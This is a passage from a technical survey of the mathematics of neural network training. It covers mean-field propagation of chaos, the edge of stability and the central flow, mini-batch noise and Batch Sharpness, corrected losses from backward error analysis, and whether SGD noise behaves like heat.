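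Mini-batches add an error that vanishes as the variance of the gradients and the step size go to zero. Suzuki and colleagues measure its effect by the total computation needed to reach an excess of $\varepsilon$ with $N$ training examples. Leaving out logarithms and the dependence on $\alpha$ and $T$, this computation grows like $N/\varepsilon$ with full gradients and like $1/\varepsilon^2$ with mini-batches, so mini-batches need less when $N$ is larger than $1/\varepsilon$. Under an extra smoothness condition, the computation with mini-batches grows like $1/\varepsilon^{3/2}$.

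The width term contains a factor of $1/\alpha$. If $K=1$, $\gamma=0.01$, $T=0.1$ and $\alpha$ equals its lower bound, $T/\alpha$ is about 490 million, so the bound requires an impractically large number of neurons. The 2025 paper replaces this term with a constant divided by $m$. The constant depends on the smoothness of the loss and the size of the neurons' outputs, but not on $\alpha$. The proof applies the log-Sobolev inequality to one neuron at a time, holding the others fixed. *Uniform-in-N log-Sobolev inequality* (Chewi and Nitanda, 2024) had already shown that the stationary distribution of the whole finite network satisfies such an inequality with a constant independent of the width. The number of neurons required is no longer exponential in $1/T$, but the guaranteed training time still is, because neither result removes $\alpha$ from the exponent.

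The neurons start as independent draws and then influence one another, but in a wide network any small group of them stays nearly independent. Mathematicians call this propagation of chaos, where "chaos" means independence. Arnese and Lacker proved that for $k$ out of $m$ neurons, the relative entropy between their joint distribution and $k$ independent draws from $\mu_t$ is of order $k^2/m^2$, which cannot be improved in general. Older coupling arguments give only $k/m$ for the squared Wasserstein distance, so for one neuron in a thousand the new rate is $10^{-6}$ instead of $10^{-3}$, constants aside. On a fixed time interval, the proof needs noise and an interaction with six bounded derivatives. For the bound to hold at all times, Arnese and Lacker also require a weak interaction and strong convexity along transport paths. The network with output $w^2$ lacks that convexity unless weight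 decay is strong, because moving its neurons from $1$ to $-1$ raises the loss on the way.

### Wide networks without added noise

Practitioners rarely add noise to each neuron, so bounds for the noiseless flow are closer to practice. In *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025) argue that log-Sobolev bounds only move the exponential factor from the width into the running time. They studied targets that depend on the input through a single direction. Some of these take a time of order $d^{k/2}$ to learn, where $k \ge 4$ is the information exponent, the lowest degree of polynomial that correlates with the target. Over such times, the old factor $e^{Kt}$ is too large to be useful. Glasgow and colleagues showed that, with numbers of neurons and examples polynomial in $d$, the finite network tracks the infinite one until it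 has learned the target. Their conditions include a strongly convex landscape near the solution and a limit on how much disturbing one neuron affects the rest.

In *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* (November 2026), Glasgow and Bruna dropped the condition on the landscape and extended the comparison to all times. They track the gap between each neuron and its counterpart in the infinite network. Sampling the initial neurons introduces an error of order $1/\sqrt m$, which the interaction between neurons damps. Only the curvature of $V[\mu]$ can amplify the gap, and for squared error this curvature is proportional to the network's remaining error. The amplification fades once the excess loss $R_t$ of the infinite network is small, and the total amplification is at most exponential in $\int_0^\infty\sqrt{R_t}\,dt$.

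If that integral grows no faster than $\log d$ and $R_t$ falls like $t^{-c}$, the mean squared difference between the outputs of the two networks is at most a polynomial in $d$ times

$$m^{-\min(1,\,c/6)}$$

at all times. A loss that falls like $t^{-3}$ thus gives the rate $1/\sqrt m$, and one that falls like $t^{-6}$ gives $1/m$. The integral is finite only if $c$ exceeds 2. The same argument covers finite training sets and finite steps. The main gap is the assumed rate of decay, which Glasgow and Bruna checked in simulations on several synthetic problems and found in many of them when the target was smooth enough.

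### More than two layers

A single $\mu$ can describe the network only if it has one hidden layer. In a deeper network, each neuron in the second hidden layer has an incoming weight from every neuron in the first. Its number of parameters grows with the first layer's width, so the neurons cannot be placed in a fixed space $\mathbb R^d$, and the two layers' distributions cannot vary independently.

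Nguyen (2019) studied multilayer networks in *Mean Field Limit of the Learning Dynamics of Multilayer Neural Networks*, and Nguyen and Huy Tuan Pham later proved global convergence for three-layer networks in a mean-field regime. *A Functional-Space Mean-Field Theory of Partially-Trained Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) works in a space of functions, with only part of the network trained. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* uses dynamical mean-field theory for multilayer networks that learn features, tracking self-consistent averages of the network's activity during training.

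Researchers have also proved propagation of chaos for residual networks and deep transformers. In the transformer results that Glasgow and Bruna cite, however, the particles are the vectors that represent a text's tokens, which change from layer to layer as the network processes the text. Those theorems therefore do not describe how training changes the weights.

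## What does a finite step size change?

Wibisono's condition for a gradient step to be an optimal transport, that no curvature exceeds $1/\eta$, comes from a theorem of Yann Brenier. If the starting distribution has a density, the optimal map is always the gradient of a convex function, and any map of that form is optimal. A step of gradient descent has the form

$$\theta-\eta\nabla L(\theta)=\nabla\Big(\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2-\eta L(\theta)\Big),$$

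and the function in brackets is convex as long as the curvature of $L$ stays below $1/\eta$ in every direction. Negative curvature does no harm, however strong it is.

In a quadratic valley with curvature $\lambda$, one step multiplies the displacement $x$ from the minimum by $1-\eta\lambda$. At $\eta\lambda=1$ every run lands on the minimum. Between 1 and 2 the runs overshoot but end up closer to it. At $\eta\lambda=2$ each run jumps from $x$ to $-x$, so a symmetric cloud does not change, and $W_2$ between the cloud before and after the step is zero although every run has moved. Above 2 the runs diverge.

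A step with $\eta\lambda>1$ reverses the order of points on a line, which a smooth flow cannot do because its points cannot pass one another. How much this matters depends on the curvature encountered during training.

### The edge of stability

In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and four co-authors reported that when full-batch gradient descent trains a neural network, the sharpness $S$ typically rises to about the limit $2/\eta$ and hovers there. The sharpness is the largest curvature of the loss at the current weights. While it hovers, the loss goes up and down from step to step but falls in the long run. They named this the edge of stability. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) shows a typical case, an image classifier with $\eta=0.01$ whose sharpness reaches $2/\eta=200$ at about step 2,900. Why the sharpness rises remains unexplained.

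A quadratic model predicts divergence as soon as $S$ passes $2/\eta$. The explanation for why real runs survive needs the next term of the Taylor series. Let $u$ be the sharpest direction, and let a run oscillate along it at a displacement $x$ from its average position $\bar\theta$. Then

$$\nabla L(\bar\theta+xu)\approx\nabla L(\bar\theta)+xS\,u+\tfrac12x^2\,\nabla S(\bar\theta).$$

The term $xSu$ changes sign each time the weights jump from one side of the valley to the other. The last term keeps the same sign, so every step also moves the weights a little towards lower sharpness. This movement gets larger as the oscillation grows, until it brings $S$ back below $2/\eta$. The oscillation then dies down and the sharpness can rise again.

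Cohen and colleagues average over the oscillation, which removes the middle term. The average position follows what they call the central flow,

$$\frac{d\bar\theta}{dt}=-\nabla L-\frac m2\,\nabla S,\qquad m=\frac{-2\,\nabla S\cdot\nabla L}{\|\nabla S\|^2},$$

where $m$ is the mean of $x^2$. Its value follows from the requirement that $S$ stay at $2/\eta$. Below the threshold $m$ is zero and the equation is ordinary gradient flow. (This is the version for one unstable direction; the general one replaces $m$ by a covariance matrix.) In the image classifier, the central flow stayed close to gradient descent long after gradient flow had drifted away, and $m$ matched the measured size of the oscillations.

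*The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) gives an example with two weights and the loss $\frac12(y+x)x^2-0.01\,(x+y)$. The valley floor lies near $x=0$, where the sharpness is $y$. With step size $\eta=0.3$, each step changes $y$ by $0.3\,(0.01-x^2/2)$. While $x$ is tiny, $y$ rises by 0.003 a step, until it reaches $2/0.3\approx6.67$ and $x$ begins to oscillate. $y$ stops rising once $x^2$ averages 0.02, so $x$ jumps between roughly $-0.14$ and $0.14$.

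The usual limit $\eta\to0$ cannot produce this behaviour, because the threshold $2/\eta$ then goes to infinity. Berthier keeps $\eta$ fixed and makes the slope $\varepsilon$ along the valley floor small. The oscillation then takes a couple of steps, a cycle of rising and falling sharpness takes about $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ steps, and the drift along the valley takes about $1/\varepsilon$ steps. The central flow is the leading term. Berthier presents the derivation as a conjecture with strong evidence, and notes that the prediction fails for some artificially constructed losses.

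Other models keep more detail than the central flow, which holds the sharpness $S$ at exactly $2/\eta$. *Edge Flow* (2026) models the size of the oscillation with its own differential equation, so it reproduces the sharpness overshoot when a run first reaches the edge. *Rod Flow* (2026) tracks gradient descent precisely on a small test loss where ordinary gradient flow settles in a minimum that is too sharp. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) relates these approaches to one another and describes the central flow as gradient flow confined to a region of limited sharpness.

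At the edge, the averaged runs follow steepest descent on the loss with the component along $\nabla S$ removed, so the loss at the average position falls at a rate below $\|\nabla L\|^2$. The convergence theorems that let $\eta$ go to zero do not cover this regime.

### Mini-batches and the edge

With mini-batches the sharpness usually levels off below $2/\eta$, and smaller batches give lower values. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found another quantity that does settle at $2/\eta$. They call it Batch Sharpness:

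$$\frac{\mathbb E_b\big[\nabla L_b^{\top}\,\nabla^2L_b\,\nabla L_b\big]}{\mathbb E_b\big[\|\nabla L_b\|^2\big]}.$$

This is the curvature of a batch's own loss $L_b$ in the direction of that batch's gradient, averaged with more weight on batches with large gradients. The threshold has a simple meaning. To second order, a step changes the loss of the batch that produced it by

$$-\eta\|\nabla L_b\|^2+\frac{\eta^2}2\nabla L_b^{\top}\,\nabla^2L_b\,\nabla L_b ,$$

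and the average of this is positive exactly when Batch Sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$.

SGD always fluctuates, so fluctuations alone don't show that training has reached an edge of stability. Andreyev and Beneventano therefore changed the settings during training. When they cut the batch size after Batch Sharpness had reached $2/\eta$, the loss spiked and the run moved to a less sharp region. The full-batch sharpness had stayed below $2/\eta$ throughout, so it cannot have set the stability limit. They tested only image classifiers, mostly with a fixed learning rate.

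They also compared SGD at $B=16$ with full-batch descent plus artificial noise. With isotropic Gaussian noise, or Gaussian noise whose variance they matched for each parameter, the sharpness did not settle well below $2/\eta$ as it did with SGD. It did so only when they weighted the examples randomly, which makes the curvature fluctuate along with the gradient. The Langevin algorithm and SGD can thus end up in regions of different sharpness because of curvature fluctuations, which the covariance $C$ does not include.

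Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, give a different account of the gap, based on gradient noise alone. Write $y=S-2/\eta$. A step then takes the displacement $x$ to $-(1+\eta y)x$ plus noise of variance $\eta^2c/B$, where $c=u^\top Cu$. The balance between rising sharpness and the restoring push still requires $x^2$ to average $m$. Since the noise supplies part of that, the rest of the motion has to contract, and

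$$(1+\eta y)^2m+\frac{\eta^2c}{B}=m\quad\Longrightarrow\quad y\approx-\frac{\eta\,c}{2Bm}.$$

They trained a small network on 5,000 images with $\eta=0.01$, which puts the threshold at 200. The sharpness settled at 207.8 with the full batch, 207.4 with $B=1{,}000$ and 190.8 with $B=50$. In a convolutional network it fell from 202 to 131 at $B=50$. The gap shrank as $B^{-1.27}$, while the formula predicts $B^{-1}$ if everything else stays fixed. Andreyev and Beneventano had found no consistent power law across their networks.

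The two accounts also differ on artificial noise. Under Liao and colleagues' formula, Gaussian noise should lower the sharpness as much as mini-batch noise with the same variance along $u$. The artificial noise in the earlier comparison may have been weaker in that direction, which would reconcile the results. An experiment that matches $c$ exactly could resolve the disagreement.

### A corrected loss

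When the curvature is well below $1/\eta$, a flow can approximate a finite step, and a small change to the loss makes the approximation more accurate. Backward error analysis, a method from numerical analysis, finds this change by looking for an equation that the approximate scheme solves more accurately than the original one. David Barrett and Benoit Dherin applied it to gradient descent.

Suppose that gradient flow on $L+\eta L_1$, run for a time $\eta$, ends where one step of gradient descent on $L$ ends. By Taylor's theorem the flow arrives at

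$$\theta-\eta\nabla L-\eta^2\nabla L_1+\frac{\eta^2}2\nabla^2L\,\nabla L+O(\eta^3),$$

while the step arrives at $\theta-\eta\nabla L$. The terms of order $\eta^2$ must cancel, so $\nabla L_1=\frac12\nabla^2L\,\nabla L$, which is the gradient of $\frac14\|\nabla L\|^2$. Gradient descent therefore follows, to this order, the gradient flow of

$$L+\frac\eta4\|\nabla L\|^2 .$$

On the bowl with $\lambda=1$ and $\eta=0.1$, a step multiplies $\theta$ by 0.9. Plain gradient flow gives 0.9048, and the corrected flow gives 0.9003. Adding all the higher terms would replace the curvature $\lambda$ with $-\log(1-\eta\lambda)/\eta$. The series for this converges only when $\eta\lambda<1$, and the step stops being an optimal transport past the same threshold. At the edge of stability, $\eta\lambda=2$, the true factor is $-1$ and the corrected flow gives 0.018. Cohen and colleagues also found that, on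 neural networks, the correction helped slightly while training was stable but failed at the edge, where most of the error of gradient flow arises.

The correction can still have a lasting effect, because it treats weights differently even when the loss does not. Take the network with loss $\frac12(ab-1)^2$. Multiplying $a$ by some number and dividing $b$ by it leaves the loss unchanged, and along plain gradient flow $a^2-b^2$ stays constant. One step of gradient descent gives

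$$a_{k+1}^2-b_{k+1}^2=\big(1-\eta^2(a_kb_k-1)^2\big)\,(a_k^2-b_k^2).$$

If the steps are small, the two weights keep getting closer in size as long as any error remains. Ziyin and colleagues prove more generally that the penalty breaks rescaling symmetries like this one but preserves rotational ones.

Samuel Smith and colleagues extended the calculation to mini-batches in 2021, for programs that shuffle the data and go through all $n$ batches once. To second order, the $n$ steps contain a term $\eta^2\,\nabla^2L_k\nabla L_j$ for each pair in which batch $j$ comes before batch $k$. Averaging over all orders gives every pair with $j\ne k$ the weight one half. The pairs with $j=k$ never occur, because no batch follows itself, and their absence changes the corrected loss to

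$$L+\frac\eta{4n}\sum_{b=1}^n\|\nabla L_b\|^2\;\approx\;L+\frac\eta4\Big(\|\nabla L\|^2+\frac{\operatorname{tr}C}{B}\Big).$$

The extra term favours weights at which the examples have similar gradients, and it can remain positive at a minimum, where $\nabla L=0$. It depends on the shuffling; with independent batches, the average path has only the penalty on $\|\nabla L\|^2$, and $C$ enters through the spread between runs. The expansion also requires the weights to change little during a full pass over the data, which is a restrictive condition when the data set is large.

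### The term that the diffusion equation drops

The same order of $\eta$ is the subject of a dispute about the stochastic modified equation. Ignashin and colleagues expand the exact law of SGD in powers of the step size:

$$\rho_{k+1}=\rho_k+\eta\,\nabla\cdot(\rho_k\nabla L)+\frac{\eta^2}2\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial^2}{\partial\theta_i\partial\theta_j}\left[\Big(\frac{C_{ij}}B+\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_j}\Big)\rho_k\right]+O(\eta^3).$$

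The usual diffusion equation includes $C/B$ but omits the product of gradients beside it. They argue that this is inconsistent, since both terms are multiplied by $\eta^2$.

Their toy model shows what can go wrong. It has a single weight, and each batch has the loss $G\theta+\frac12H\theta^2$. The slope $G$ has mean zero and variance $d$, and the curvature $H$ has mean $\lambda$ and variance $\Gamma$, both Gaussian. For runs centred on the minimum, the variance $V$ obeys

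$$\text{SGD:}\quad V_{k+1}=\big[(1-\eta\lambda)^2+\eta^2\Gamma\big]V_k+\eta^2d,$$
$$\text{diffusion equation:}\quad \frac{dV}{dt}=-(2\lambda-\eta\Gamma)V+\eta d .$$

Let $\lambda=1$, $\eta=0.5$ and $\Gamma=3.2$. The diffusion equation predicts that $V$ settles at $0.5d/0.4=1.25\,d$. Under SGD the factor in square brackets is $0.25+0.8=1.05$, so $V$ grows by 5% plus the constant $\eta^2d$ at each step and never settles. $V$ settles under SGD only if the step size is below 0.476, whereas the diffusion equation predicts that it settles for any step size below 0.625.

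The example is correct but extreme, since the curvature is negative in more than a quarter of the batches. The variance grows because of rare runs in which several batches in a row have extreme curvature, not because most runs diverge. If we leave out $G$, the factor $|1-\eta H|$ has a geometric mean of about 0.55, so a typical run approaches the minimum quickly.

To correct this, Ignashin and colleagues add the product of gradients to the noise of the diffusion equation. In the toy model, this gives exactly the right condition and final variance. But the correction is odd, because full-batch runs that start at the same point always stay together, and the added noise would separate them. The diffusion equation also produces its own second-order terms over a full time $\eta$. Once these are included, the term missing at order $\eta^2$ is the drift from the penalty $\frac\eta4\|\nabla L\|^2$.

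Neither repair is good at everything. The table uses $\lambda=1$, $\eta=0.1$ and $\Gamma=0$, first without noise and then with $d=1$.

| Description | Variance after one noiseless step from 4 | Final variance with noise |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 3.240 | 0.0526 |
| Diffusion equation | 3.275 | 0.0500 |
| Diffusion equation with corrected loss | 3.242 | 0.0476 |
| Diffusion equation with added noise | 3.308 | 0.0526 |

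The corrected loss improves the approach to the minimum and worsens the final spread, and the added noise does the opposite.

Ignashin and colleagues also tested predictions of the final variance on a language model with 6.6 million parameters. They started 50 SGD runs from one trained solution and measured their spread along the 20 sharpest directions, where the curvature was about 50. At $\eta=0.001$ the discrete formula and the diffusion equation agreed within 3%. At $\eta=0.01$ the diffusion equation predicted a spread about 23% too small, while the discrete formula stayed within the error bars. Almost all of this gap comes from the same finite-step effect that biases the Langevin algorithm, which alone would make the prediction 25% too small at $\eta\lambda=0.5$. The test therefore supports the finite-step correction, but gives little evidence about the fluctuating curvature that causes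 the failure in the toy model. It also used smaller steps than the training, which ran at $\eta=0.05$. At that step size $\eta\lambda$ would exceed 2 in these directions, and the formula for a quadratic loss would predict no finite spread.

Zhiyuan Li, Sadhika Malladi and Sanjeev Arora used a different method to test the diffusion equation in 2021. Simulating it directly takes far too many tiny steps, so they devised a scheme that needs less computation and replaces each SGD step with $l$ steps of size $\eta/l$. Each of these smaller steps combines two batch gradients, with weights $\frac12(1+\sqrt{2l-1})$ and $\frac12(1-\sqrt{2l-1})$. The weights sum to one, so the average gradient stays the same, while the covariance of the noise grows by a factor of $l$, which keeps the noise per unit of time constant. At $l=1$ the scheme is plain SGD, and as $l$ grows it approaches the diffusion equation.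 On common image classifiers, they found that the equation could capture both the course of training and the accuracy on new data.

These results are compatible with a wrong variance in the sharpest directions, since accuracy is a much coarser measure than the distribution of the weights. They also fit the expansion above, because the dropped term is small compared with the batch noise whenever $\|\nabla L\|^2$ is much smaller than $\operatorname{tr}C/B$, as it often is with small batches. With large batches, the dropped term is larger than the batch noise. In the full-batch limit, the diffusion equation becomes gradient flow, which Cohen and colleagues point out is a poor description at the edge of stability.

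### Four measures of irreversibility

Unlike gradient flow, gradient descent cannot retrace its path by running backwards. Ziyin and colleagues measure this irreversibility in four ways. They write a step as $-\eta U$, so that $U=\nabla L$ for gradient descent, and show that after suitable scaling all four measures equal $\frac\eta4\|U\|^2$ to leading order. The theorem assumes that $U$ has a symmetric matrix of derivatives, as every gradient does. On the bowl with $\lambda=1$, $\eta=0.1$ and $\theta=1$, the formula gives 0.025.

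| Measure | What it compares | Value on the bowl |
|---|---|---|
| Discretisation error | One step and the exact flow over the same time | 0.0242 |
| Time renormalisation | One step and two steps of half the size | 0.0250 |
| Time-reversal asymmetry | The starting point and the result of a step forward and a step back | 0.0250 |
| Entropy production | The probabilities of a step and of its reverse | 0.0226 |

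In the third row, for instance, the step forward goes from 1 to 0.9. The step back uses the gradient at 0.9 and ends at 0.99, which is 0.01 short of the starting point.

The ordinary entropy production of such a step is infinite, so Ziyin and colleagues add artificial Gaussian noise, multiply the entropy production by the noise variance, and let the variance go to zero. Up to a constant, this is temperature times entropy production, which for the ideal flow is the mean squared velocity. The fourth measure therefore recovers the dissipation of gradient flow, multiplied by $\eta/4$. The other three agree because each picks out the same second-order term, $\frac12\nabla^2L\,\nabla L$.

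The mathematics supports the claim that finite steps add a penalty on large updates. This is weaker than the conclusion they draw, that training tends to follow paths with low entropy production. The penalty is of order $\eta$, and the loss outweighs it except where the loss is nearly flat. In a valley with a single minimum, the penalty cannot change where the runs end up.

In a network with many solutions, a larger step size might drive the weights to a place where the updates are smaller. To test this, Ziyin and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer, the architecture behind most language models, to reverse sequences of 16 random symbols, with 5% of the target symbols corrupted. They used the optimiser Adam, which rescales each weight's step. After 1,000 steps they multiplied the learning rate by 5, left it unchanged or divided it by 5, and trained for another 1,000 steps. They measured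 fluctuation as the squared length of the update divided by the learning rate, averaged over three runs.

The larger learning rate led to lower fluctuation in the transformer but higher fluctuation in linear regression, which has a single minimum. The fluctuation measure equals $\eta\|U\|^2$, so for it to fall in the transformer when $\eta$ rises fivefold, $\|U\|^2$ must shrink by more than a factor of five.

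Other mechanisms could produce the same drop. According to *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026), full-batch Adam has an edge of stability where the largest curvature, after Adam's rescaling, stays near $38/\eta$. Raising the learning rate fivefold divides that value by five, which could push the weights into a flatter region without any principle of minimal entropy production. Adam's running average of squared gradients could also be responsible, since it reaches back about 1,000 steps with the settings in this experiment. If the jump in the learning rate caused a burst of large gradients, that average would have shortened the updates for most of the remaining run.

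The result therefore holds for one small transformer on one artificial task, with an optimiser that meets the theorem's symmetry condition only in special cases. It also concerns the size of successive updates within a run, and these updates can shrink while the spread of $\rho$ across runs grows.

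## Does mini-batch noise act like heat?

Smaller steps would remove the errors described in the last section, but the noise would stay just as uneven across directions. Heat pushes a particle equally hard in every direction, regardless of the shape of the loss around it, while the strength of mini-batch noise in each direction depends on the data, the network and the current weights. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* lists SGD noise as the counterpart of temperature among its physical analogies, but also warns that anisotropic noise need not lead to a Gibbs distribution.

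The comparison with heat can fail in two ways. The runs may settle into a stationary distribution other than the Gibbs distribution of $L$. Probability may also keep circulating after the distribution has stopped changing. An example with two weights is enough to distinguish these failures.

### One valley, three kinds of noise

Write $\varepsilon=\eta/(2B)$. Near a minimum, let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and treat $C$ as constant. The runs then settle into a Gaussian whose covariance $\Sigma$ balances the pull of the valley against the noise:

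$$H\Sigma+\Sigma H=2\varepsilon C.$$

Along the axes of the valley, with curvatures $\lambda_i$, the solution is $\Sigma_{ij}=2\varepsilon C_{ij}/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$. The table gives the result for curvatures 1 and 4.

| Noise covariance $C$ | Variance of $\theta_1$ | Variance of $\theta_2$ | Covariance | Entropy production per unit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity matrix | $\varepsilon$ | $0.25\,\varepsilon$ | 0 | 0 |
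| Equal to $H$ | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ | 0 | 0 |
| Ones on the diagonal, 0.5 off it | $\varepsilon$ | $0.25\,\varepsilon$ | $0.2\,\varepsilon$ | 0.6 |

When $C$ is the identity matrix, the noise is equally strong in every direction, and the runs follow the Gibbs distribution at $T=\varepsilon$. When $C=H$, they spread equally in both directions, although one is four times as steep as the other. No Gibbs distribution of $L$ has this shape, and the closest one, at $T=2.5\,\varepsilon$, differs from it by a relative entropy of 0.22. Heat would give both directions the same mean loss, $T/2$, but here the mean loss is $2\varepsilon$ in the steep direction and $0.5\,\varepsilon$ in the shallow one. But there is no current, because the pull of the valley and the spreading of the runs cancel at every point.

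The noise with 0.5 off the diagonal gives each weight the same variance as isotropic noise does. The mean loss is the same too, since taking the trace of the equation for $\Sigma$ shows that it always lies $\varepsilon\operatorname{tr}C/2$ above the minimum. Only the covariance between the two weights differs. Yet the stationary distribution now has the velocity

$$v(\theta)\approx\begin{pmatrix}-0.29&1.43\\-0.36&0.29\end{pmatrix}\theta,$$

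which carries the imagined points clockwise round the ellipses of equal density, once every 9.6 units of time.

For anisotropic noise, the rate of entropy production is the mean of $v^\top(\varepsilon C)^{-1}v$, which for isotropic noise is the mean squared velocity divided by $T$. Here the rate stays at 0.6 per unit time, and because the factor $\varepsilon$ cancels, neither a larger batch nor a smaller learning rate changes it. The ideal flow produces at most its initial relative entropy to the Gibbs distribution, but the total in these runs grows without limit. After ten units of time, a viewer could on average tell a forward recording from a reversed one at odds of about 400 to 1.

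Heat flow explains the figure of 0.6. The noise is strongest along the diagonal $\theta_1=\theta_2$, with variance 1.5, and weakest at right angles to it, with variance 0.5. It acts like two heat baths at temperatures $1.5\,\varepsilon$ and $0.5\,\varepsilon$. These directions are not the axes of the valley, so the loss couples them, and energy (here, loss) flows from the hot direction to the cold one at a rate of $0.45\,\varepsilon$. Dividing this rate by the cold temperature and subtracting the same rate divided by the hot temperature gives $0.9-0.3=0.6$.

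### When does the current vanish?

Detailed balance requires $v=0$ everywhere in the stationary state. If $C$ is invertible, the velocity from the stochastic modified equation vanishes exactly when

$$C^{-1}\left(\nabla L+\varepsilon\,\nabla\cdot C\right)=\nabla\Phi$$

for some function $\Phi$, and the stationary density is then proportional to $e^{-\Phi/\varepsilon}$. In a quadratic valley with constant noise, this condition reduces to $CH=HC$, which means that the noise and the valley have the same axes. The strength of the noise along each axis can be anything.

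When the condition holds, a different measure of distance restores the gradient flow. The Fokker–Planck equation becomes

$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial t}=\nabla\cdot\big(\rho\,C\,\nabla(\Phi+\varepsilon\log\rho)\big),$$

which is steepest descent on the mean of $\Phi$ minus $\varepsilon$ times the entropy, if a small move $d\theta$ has squared length $d\theta^\top C^{-1}d\theta$. Movement is thus cheap in noisy directions. For $C=H$, the function $\Phi$ is $\frac12\|\theta\|^2$. The runs then behave like particles in a round bowl that can move more easily along one axis than along the other. If $C$ varies from place to place, the new distance follows curved shortest paths.

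This construction fails if a current remains. In that case, the theorem of Mielke, Peletier and Renger implies that no gradient flow of the relative entropy can also reproduce the random fluctuations of a cloud of runs.

With a single weight, the condition always holds, because any function of one variable is the derivative of another. This matters for studies that split a network into independent parts. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) derives a separate equation for each singular value that the network learns, and obtains the stationary distributions by assuming detailed balance. With noisy labels, these are approximately Gibbs distributions. But circulation is impossible in a one-dimensional equation, so the result cannot show whether the full set of weights circulates.

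### Chaudhari and Soatto's implicit potential

Chaudhari and Soatto developed a theory in which $C$ can have any form. They assume that a unique stationary distribution $\rho_\infty$ exists, and use it to define an implicit potential

$$\Phi=-\varepsilon\log\rho_\infty ,$$

up to a constant. By this definition the runs follow a Gibbs distribution at temperature $\varepsilon$, but for $\Phi$ instead of $L$. The part of the motion that $\Phi$ does not explain is the leftover force

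$$j=-\nabla L+C\,\nabla\Phi-\varepsilon\,\nabla\cdot C ,$$

which equals the velocity of the stationary current. Chaudhari and Soatto assume that $\nabla\cdot j=0$, so $j$ neither compresses nor expands a cloud of points. Together with stationarity, this makes $j$ perpendicular to $\nabla\Phi$, and the force drives the weights round the contours of $\Phi$. In a quadratic valley with constant noise the assumption always holds.

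Their main theorem concerns the quantity $\varepsilon D(\rho\,\|\,\rho_\infty)$, which equals the mean of $\Phi$ minus $\varepsilon$ times the entropy, plus a constant. They split the Fokker–Planck equation into

$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial t}=-\nabla\cdot(\rho\,j)+\nabla\cdot\big(\rho\,C\,\nabla(\Phi+\varepsilon\log\rho)\big)$$

and show that the first term does not affect this quantity. The second term makes it fall:

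$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\varepsilon D(\rho\,\|\,\rho_\infty)=-\int w^\top C\,w\;\rho\,d\theta,\qquad w=\nabla(\Phi+\varepsilon\log\rho).$$

The theorem holds even without the assumption on $j$ used in its proof. The first term contributes $\varepsilon\int\rho_\infty\,j\cdot\nabla(\rho/\rho_\infty)\,d\theta$. Integration by parts turns this into an integral containing the divergence $\nabla\cdot(\rho_\infty j)$, and this divergence is zero in any stationary state. The theorem is therefore a case of the general fact that relative entropy to a stationary distribution decreases with or without detailed balance.

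Chaudhari and Soatto conclude that SGD performs variational inference, meaning that it fits a distribution by minimising a free energy, for a loss $\Phi$ that differs from the loss $L$ it takes gradients of. Because $\Phi$ is defined by where the runs end up, we can use this result to make predictions only if we can calculate $\Phi$ from $L$ and $C$. We can do this near a minimum, where the Hessian has a unique factorisation $H=(C+Q)\,U$, with $U$ symmetric and $Q$ antisymmetric, and $\Phi=\frac12\theta^\top U\theta$. A nonzero $Q$ means there is a current. In the example with circulation, the nonzero entries of $Q$ are $\pm0.3$.

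For the general case, they give a formal expression for $\Phi$ and state that $\Phi$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. The claim holds for a quadratic valley with constant noise but not in general. In the earlier example of a flat loss with isotropic noise of varying strength, the density is proportional to $1/\sigma^2$, so the potential is $\varepsilon\log\sigma^2$, which depends on $\varepsilon$.

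Their remark that non-isotropic noise makes $j$ nonzero is also too strong. When $C=H$, the potential is $\frac12\|\theta\|^2$ and the leftover force is $-H\theta+H\theta=0$. Elsewhere they correctly make the weaker claim that a function $\Phi$ with $C\,\nabla\Phi=\nabla L$ need not exist. In a quadratic valley, anisotropic noise is enough to change the potential, but a leftover force also requires the noise and the valley to have different axes.

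They illustrate large currents with a potential that has two wells, at $(\pm1,0)$, and a force that circulates around the saddle point between them. When the circulation is strong enough, the weights go round the saddle point in a closed loop. However, the noise in this example is isotropic, and the circulating force is part of what they call the gradient of the loss, although the gradient of a loss cannot circulate. The example therefore does not show that mini-batch noise produces large currents.

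### Low rank and slow rhythms

Chaudhari and Soatto measured $C$ for small networks trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST and the photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Two of the networks had 13,338 and 26,982 weights, few enough to compute every eigenvalue of $C$. Almost all the eigenvalues were close to zero. The rank of $C$ was between 0.3% and 2% of the number of weights, or at most about 270 noisy directions in the smaller of these two networks. The data sets contained more images than these networks had weights, so the limit of $N-1$ on the rank does not explain the result.

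The exact percentages depend on the cutoff below which eigenvalues count as zero, which was the largest eigenvalue times the number of weights times the precision of the computer's arithmetic. In single precision, that would exclude anything below about 0.2% of the largest eigenvalue. Even so, the noise is very far from isotropic. The eigenvalues barely changed between 20%, 40% and 100% of training, and Chaudhari and Soatto infer that $C$ is nearly constant. This does not follow, because the directions of the noise could rotate without changing the eigenvalues.

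To look for currents, Chaudhari and Soatto trained a still smaller network for 100,000 epochs (passes through the data), saved the weights after each one, and discarded the first 1,000. The frequency spectrum of the changes from one epoch to the next had extra power at low frequencies, whereas pure Brownian motion would have given a flat spectrum. The weights also stayed correlated with their past over very long times. They read this as a sign of closed loops.

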